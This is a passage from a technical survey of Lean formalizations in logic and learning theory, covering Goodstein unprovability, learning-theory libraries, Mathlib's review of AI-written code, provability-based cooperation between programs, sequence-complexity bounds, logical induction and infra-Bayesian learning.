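A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove this.

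The AI-written proof of that unprovability uses a version of PA with the ω-rule, which derives "φ(*x*) for all *x*" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. The AI system also had to prove cut elimination for this calculus.

The final theorem is that PA does not prove a certain sentence σ, which makes its definitions especially risky. PA proves only true sentences, so the theorem holds for every false σ. If the formula for the next term left out "subtract 1", the sequence starting at 1 would stay at 1 forever, and σ would be false. Lean would accept a valid proof that PA does not prove σ, but the theorem would not be about Goodstein sequences. Leaving out some of PA's induction axioms would also make unprovability easier to prove. An axiom audit would not detect either error.

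Further proofs could reduce human checking. One could define the sequence as an ordinary Lean function, run it on small inputs such as 3, and prove that σ is true exactly when every such sequence reaches 0. Proving that the theory has the same theorems as the PA in Saitou and Noguchi's incompleteness results would address the other risk. People would still have to read the function and the final statement. Saitou and Noguchi do count their AI-assisted classification of provability logics as a result, but they had written its main statements themselves.

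### Four libraries with overlapping definitions

Four Lean projects on learning theory define some of the same notions independently.

| Project | Shattering | Complexity from random noise | Covers and chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Learning Theory Kernel | Any class of yes-or-no functions | Rademacher | None listed |
| FormalSLT | Finite set families, for its Sauer–Shelah bounds | Rademacher | Entropy integrals on totally bounded spaces |
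| Sonoda and colleagues | None listed | Rademacher, with and without absolute values | Centres inside the set |
| AI4SLT | None listed | Gaussian | Centres anywhere |

A theorem from one project can be used in another once both compile with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib and someone has proved how their definitions relate. Some of these proofs are short, such as the change of radius between the two kinds of cover, but others need care with details that papers rarely mention.

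For example, suppose someone wants to apply Sonoda and colleagues' bound, which is about real-valued functions, to a class of yes-or-no predictors. They could code "no" as 0 or −1. Changing from {0, 1} to {−1, 1} exactly doubles the Rademacher complexity if it is defined without absolute values, but may not if it is defined with them. Under the definition with absolute values, a class that contains only the constant "no" has complexity 0 in the first coding, but 1/2 on two points in the second. In general, the new complexity under that definition can differ from twice the old one by up to 1/√*n*, so the user has to include an extra term in the bound.

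The Formal Learning Theory Kernel and Sonoda and colleagues' project also have different assumptions. A user who combines their theorems has to satisfy the first project's measurability condition and, for uncountable classes, the second's continuity condition.

Some results now exist in several projects. For example, FormalSLT, AI4SLT and Sonoda and colleagues' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* all have entropy-integral bounds. The front page of Sonoda and colleagues' project also lists contraction inequalities for finite classes, which the project's paper had left as future work. This duplication could help with checking definitions, since independent ones are good candidates for equivalence proofs. However, the front pages of the Formal Learning Theory Kernel, FormalSLT and Sonoda and colleagues' project list no such proofs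 between projects.

### How Mathlib reviews AI contributions

Reviewed definitions in a core library would give these projects a common starting point, but Mathlib's reviewers have limited time. Rothgang (2025) proposed that contributors disclose AI use, because people and AI systems make different mistakes and reviewers need to look for different things. Another participant thought disclosure mattered most for new definitions and statements.

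The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* now tells contributors to name each AI tool and explain how they used it. It also warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code missed Mathlib's standards for generality, integration and maintainability "by a large margin".

Open proposals rose from about 1,500, the figure given by Baanen and colleagues, to just under 2,000 in September 2025, including some that were waiting for their authors or for other changes. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a Mathlib roadmap that puts the review backlog at about 300 and the median wait at about two weeks. The roadmap identifies review as the main limit on the library's growth. According to Rothgang's undated slides, *Introduction to Mathlib*, there were 60 reviewers, 28 of whom could accept a contribution.

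To test whether AI could help, Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, 500 accepted versions of proposals and 500 that people had later revised or never accepted. All 1,000 compiled. Codex correctly classified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. Many proposals may have needed changes to style or design, so the test does not directly measure whether Codex can spot a wrong definition.

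Other libraries do without human review of each contribution. In Tau Ceti, people write the plans and the review criteria, which include checking for misstated and vacuous theorems, while AI systems write and review the code. The project's developers consider AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to grow as further theorems connect the definitions to the rest of mathematics. They will not submit the code to Mathlib, but Mathlib contributors may adapt it.

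thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, quotes a more permissive proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library called "merely-true". It would automatically accept any code from an approved account that compiles without `sorry` or added axioms. The faulty definition of learnability would pass that test, so anyone importing a definition from such a library would have to check its meaning themselves. Ilin's Lean Pool lies between this proposal and Mathlib, using linters and AI judgment in place of human review.

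## What the libraries allow for agent foundations and learning theory

Gaps in the libraries make some results much harder to formalize than others. By November 2026, Lean users had formalized cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and AI agents had found and formalized a new theorem related to sequence prediction. Formalizing logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would first require combining several separate Lean projects.

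### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

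This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before they act. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate and nobody can exploit them, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA proves only true sentences, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious, since each one's action depends on a proof about the other.

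Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". By the definition of the programs, PA proves A ↔ Prov(B) and B ↔ Prov(A).

1. If A ∧ B has a proof, so does each half. PA therefore proves Prov(A ∧ B) → (Prov(A) ∧ Prov(B)).
2. Prov(B) implies A, and Prov(A) implies B, so PA proves Prov(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both programs cooperate.

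The fixed-point theorem for GL gives the same answer by calculation. Substituting one equivalence into the other gives *p* ↔ □□*p*, where *p* stands for A. ⊤ is a solution because GL proves □□⊤, and all solutions are equivalent. Defection corresponds to ⊥, which is a solution only if GL proves ¬□□⊥. GL cannot prove ¬□□⊥, because that would imply the consistency statement ¬□⊥, which GL cannot prove either.

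Lean has everything this argument needs. Saitou and Noguchi's `multidiagonal`, a diagonal lemma for several sentences at once, supplies A and B, and their `löb_theorem` completes step 3. The three steps above prove the arithmetical sentence A itself, while Saitou and Noguchi's fixed-point theorem covers the modal calculation. The modal theorems are in a separate package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, last updated in July 2026. A user could ask an AI prover for the FairBot theorem today and expect a short proof. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's 2026 Lean project ModalAgents already formalizes the wider class of programs that Barasz and colleagues studied.

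That class includes PrudentBot, which corrects a weakness of FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, where defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

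The second condition needs the extra axiom. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove that it lacks such a proof, so PA alone is not enough. With the axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. In every match in this class, the fixed-point theorem reduces each program's action to a modal formula without propositional letters. Such a formula is easy to evaluate because it is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, which are all false if PA is sound.

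*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presents a shorter argument for a different kind of agent. Let E be the statement that every agent in a group cooperates, and let each agent cooperate exactly when T proves □E → E. Then T proves □(□E → E) → E. Since E implies □E → E, T also proves □E → □(□E → E), and therefore □E → E. By D1, T proves □(□E → E), and E follows. The argument takes about 6 lines, while one that proves Löb's theorem first takes about 18. It uses D1 and D2 but not D3. That could help in Rocq, where Bailitis and colleagues left D3 unproved, though defining the agents still requires the diagonal lemma.

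### Agents that can read only short proofs

FairBot cannot run as described, because a search through proofs of every length may never end. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches only proofs of at most *k* symbols. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that such programs still cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough.

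To formalize this, Duclaux and colleagues added a definition of proof length to Saitou and Noguchi's library. Their proof system, S, is PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Agents based on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. A reader has to check ten new definitions and those in the underlying library. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* also describes a Lean formalization of such programs, with manually written proofs for nine of them.

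Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question about how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof in S into another proof of the same length. Exactly one of the two programs therefore cooperates when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever *k* is. The argument relies on a symmetry that the team built into S, whose axioms do not specify which action is numbered 0 and which is numbered 1. A system that fixes those numbers would not automatically have this symmetry.

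The theorem about two copies of DupocBot establishes only that some proof budget *k* is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the related open problem of bounding the length of the shortest proof of σ, given an *n*-symbol proof of Prov(σ) → σ. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would help show how large a proof budget two agents need.

Another difficulty is that proving a search failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof in S, of at most *k* symbols, that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a false sentence. The search therefore fails and the program defects, but S has no proof of this with at most *k* symbols.

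This matters when one program's action depends on another's failed search. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires a short proof that CupodTrollBot's search failed. The Lean theorem therefore states that both programs cooperate if such a proof exists and that DupocBot defects otherwise. Showing that the proof exists would also show that S can prove "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction" in about *n* symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues believe is an open question.

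Of the 36 pairings among the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main set, two depend on a question of this kind. PrudentBot avoided a similar obstacle by using a stronger theory, but they point out that bounded agents can only increase their budget. An AI prover could work out many new matches today, but the two conditional ones need new mathematics, and a larger library would not settle them.

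### Copying and interleaving

Solomonoff induction predicts sequences well, but no program can compute it exactly. Vanessa Kosoy has looked for predictors that run in polynomial time and make few mistakes on sequences with short descriptions of some restricted kind. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) compares two of Kosoy's measures of description length.

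Zipline complexity measures how hard a word is to build by interleaving. The zip operation takes one symbol from each of several words in turn and stops at the first missing symbol, so zip(abc, AB, 1234) is aA1bB2c. A zipline program is a series of steps that each zip two or more inputs. An input can be a single letter or the result of an earlier step, and can be repeated. The size of the program is the total number of inputs, and ZLC(*x*) is the smallest size of a program whose final word begins with *x*.

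Arithmetic repetition complexity (ARC) measures how easily one can describe a word by copying. A description consists of literals, such as "position 0 holds a 1", and equations. Each equation sets the symbols at positions *a*, *a* + *s*, *a* + 2*s* and so on equal, in order, to those at positions *b*, *b* + *t*, *b* + 2*t* and so on. ARC(*x*) is the smallest number of literals and equations needed to fill in every position of *x*, copying only from earlier positions to later ones.

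For example, let *x* be the 1,024-symbol string 0101…01. Two literals and the equation "each symbol equals the one two places earlier" describe *x* completely, so ARC(*x*) = 3. A zipline program can produce 512 zeros in nine doubling steps and 512 ones in nine more, then zip them. Each of these 19 steps has two inputs, so ZLC(*x*) is at most 38.

Kosoy has a polynomial-time predictor that makes at most a constant times ARC(*x*) · log *n* mistakes on a word *x* of length *n*. No known polynomial-time predictor has a comparable guarantee for ZLC, but this one would have it if ARC were never much larger than ZLC. Kosoy proved that ARC(*x*) is at most a constant times *n*^(1/3) · ZLC(*x*), and asked whether this was the best possible bound. Mayer proves that the optimal exponent is 1/4:

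ARC(*x*) ≤ 2*n*^(1/4) · ZLC(*x*).

Conversely, for any exponent *c* below 1/4 and every large enough *n*, some binary word of length *n* has ARC(*x*) ≥ *n*^*c* · ZLC(*x*). For a word of a trillion symbols, Kosoy's bound allows ARC to be about 45,000 times ZLC, while the new bound allows at most 2,000 times. The lower bound rules out getting a good predictor for ZLC this way, but a different predictor may still exist.

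**The upper bound.** The proof converts a zipline program into literals and equations. If the program uses an intermediate word in several places, that word appears in *x* along several arithmetic progressions, and one can copy its symbols from whichever progression reaches them first. The following lemma limits how long a progression with a larger step can stay ahead. Suppose that *st* + *i* < *rt* + *j*, where *s* > *r* and each offset is smaller than its step. Then (*s* − *r*)*t* < *j* − *i* < *r*. Multiplying by *t* gives

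*t*² ≤ (*s* − *r*)*t*² ≤ *rt* ≤ *st* + *i* < *n*,

so *t* is below √*n*. Mayer describes the first symbols of each intermediate word one by one, up to a cutoff that depends on a number μ, and copies the rest in long stretches. The cost per input of the program is of order μ + √*n*/μ, which is smallest when μ is about *n*^(1/4).

Mayer proves the lower bound by constructing words that contain random bits from many sources. An equation that copies new bits from *u* different sources holds by chance with probability about 2^(−*u*). The start and step of each progression determine the equations that matter, so there are at most *n*⁴ of them. When *u* is a large enough multiple of log *n*, probably none of them holds. Each equation can then copy only a few random bits, so describing the word takes many equations.

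Words, progressions and zipline programs are finite objects, and the random construction involves finitely many relevant choices, so the theorem can be proved by counting, without measure theory or a definition of a computable function. Besides basic facts about numbers and finite sets, the project took two of Chebyshev's bounds on prime numbers from Mathlib.

Mayer reports that Lean proofs cover every numbered statement and proof step of the paper's own development, except where some comparisons with other measures rely on cited results. The proofs use only Lean's standard axioms. The formalization does not cover Kosoy's predictor, so the consequences for prediction still depend on Kosoy's papers. Proving in Lean that the predictor runs in polynomial time would require a machine model, such as Complexitylib's.

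AI agents found the proofs in several rounds. OpenAI's Codex found a first separation with exponent 1/6 and an upper bound correct up to a logarithmic factor. Claude Opus then found a lower bound with an exponent approaching 1/4. Claude agents wrote the Lean code, and Codex checked that its statements matched the paper. Codex also audited the whole paper four times, and three of those audits led to corrections. Mayer chose the questions and checked the Lean definitions and statements of the main theorems. These definitions are short, so checking them is much easier than checking a new theory of learning.

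An AI prover could use the same definitions to work on questions that Mayer leaves open, such as whether some fixed power of ZLC(*x*) bounds ARC(*x*) regardless of *n*. If so, Kosoy's predictor would make few mistakes on every word with a very small zipline program.

### Logical induction

Some sentences of arithmetic are too hard to settle in practice, such as "the 10^100th digit of π is 7". A logical inductor assigns such sentences prices that behave like probabilities. As Levine describes it, the inductor prices each sentence every day, while a separate process gradually reveals theorems. The prices must not allow any polynomial-time trader with bounded risk to make unlimited profit by buying and selling sentences.

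For example, suppose the process has revealed φ but the price of φ stays at 0.3. A trader can then buy one share every day and gain 0.7 a day without limit, because each share is certain to be worth 1. The price of a proved sentence must therefore approach 1. Before it finds a proof, an agent could use such prices to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate.

Stating the definition in Lean would draw on several projects. Saitou and Noguchi's library has arithmetical sentences and their proofs, Mathlib has programs that list the members of a set, and Complexitylib has a machine model for defining polynomial-time traders. Someone would still have to define trading strategies, holdings and profit, and encode them as strings for the machines. Prices can be rational numbers, which programs can compute exactly, so the definition avoids the approximations that Solomonoff's prior requires.

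Proving that a logical inductor exists would take more work. The standard construction combines all polynomial-time traders into one and chooses each day's prices so that the combined trader cannot make a significant profit. Choosing the prices uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which a project would have to import or prove. A December 2026 search of arXiv found no Lean work on logical induction, though an unpublished project may exist. An AI prover could sensibly start by writing the definitions and proving that every logical inductor's prices converge, which would also test the definitions.

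### Infra-Bayesian learning

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesian learning for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Its simplest form replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The lowest expected payoff of a ticket that pays 1 on heads is 0.4, and for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, it is 0.3. Together the tickets always pay 1, which is more than 0.4 + 0.3. Lowest expected payoffs therefore do not add up as ordinary expected payoffs do, and many of Mathlib's theorems about integrals do not apply to them.

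To learn from evidence, the agent must also keep track of the payoffs it would have received if events had gone differently, so the theory uses sets of pairs, each consisting of a measure, whose total mass need not be 1, and a nonnegative constant. Mathlib has finite measures and convex sets, so an AI prover could start with a version for finitely many outcomes. A general theory would need such sets over infinite histories, and a universal agent like AIXI would also need a suitable computable family of them. The December search did not cover Lean work on infra-Bayesian learning, so how much exists is unknown.

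### Agreement, commitments and cited theorems

Aumann's agreement theorem is easier to formalize, because the proof in the finite case needs only partitions and conditional probabilities. Two agents start with the same probability distribution and receive different information. If it is common knowledge that one now gives an event E probability *q* and the other gives it *r*, then *q* = *r*. In the finite case, common knowledge provides an event M that can be partitioned according to either agent's information. The first agent gives E probability *q* in every part of M, so averaging shows that the probability of E given M is *q*. The same argument for the second agent gives *r*. Ilin cites a 2026 Lean formalization of the theorem by Chen, Eltschig and colleagues.

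Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* takes a different approach to cooperation from FairBot's. The Lean code covers a wrapper that makes the agents' commitments binding, so the approach is meant for agents that cannot read each other's code.

New papers in statistics and learning theory also differ in how much their formalizations leave unproved. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of its results that use only Lean's standard axioms. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) has a formalization written by Claude that takes five published results as hypotheses. One is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the sum of *n* independent random variables strays from its mean as *n* grows. Formalizing the paper still led to improvements in three parts of it.

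### What each result still needs

| Result | Available in Lean | Missing or unknown | Possible task for an AI prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between FairBots | Diagonal lemma, Löb's theorem, GL fixed points | Nothing essential | Prove the outcomes for new agents |
| Cooperation with short proofs | Proof length, outcomes for large *k* | Explicit budgets, the cost of proving that a search failed | Work out matches that do not depend on a failed search |
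| Mayer's bounds on ARC and ZLC | Both measures and both bounds | Nothing | Study the remaining open questions |
| Kosoy's predictor for ARC | ARC, machine models | The predictor, its mistake bound and its running time | Prove the mistake bound |
| Logical induction | Arithmetical sentences, provability, polynomial time | Traders, profit, the existence proof | Write the definitions and prove convergence |
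| Infra-Bayesian learning | Finite measures, convex sets | Status of lowest expectations and updating unknown | Develop the case of finitely many outcomes |
| Efficient PAC learning | PAC learnability, machine models | A definition that connects them | Prove that a program learns intervals in polynomial time |
| Anytime-validity results for e-processes | The paper's own arguments | Proofs of five cited results | Prove the law of the iterated logarithm |
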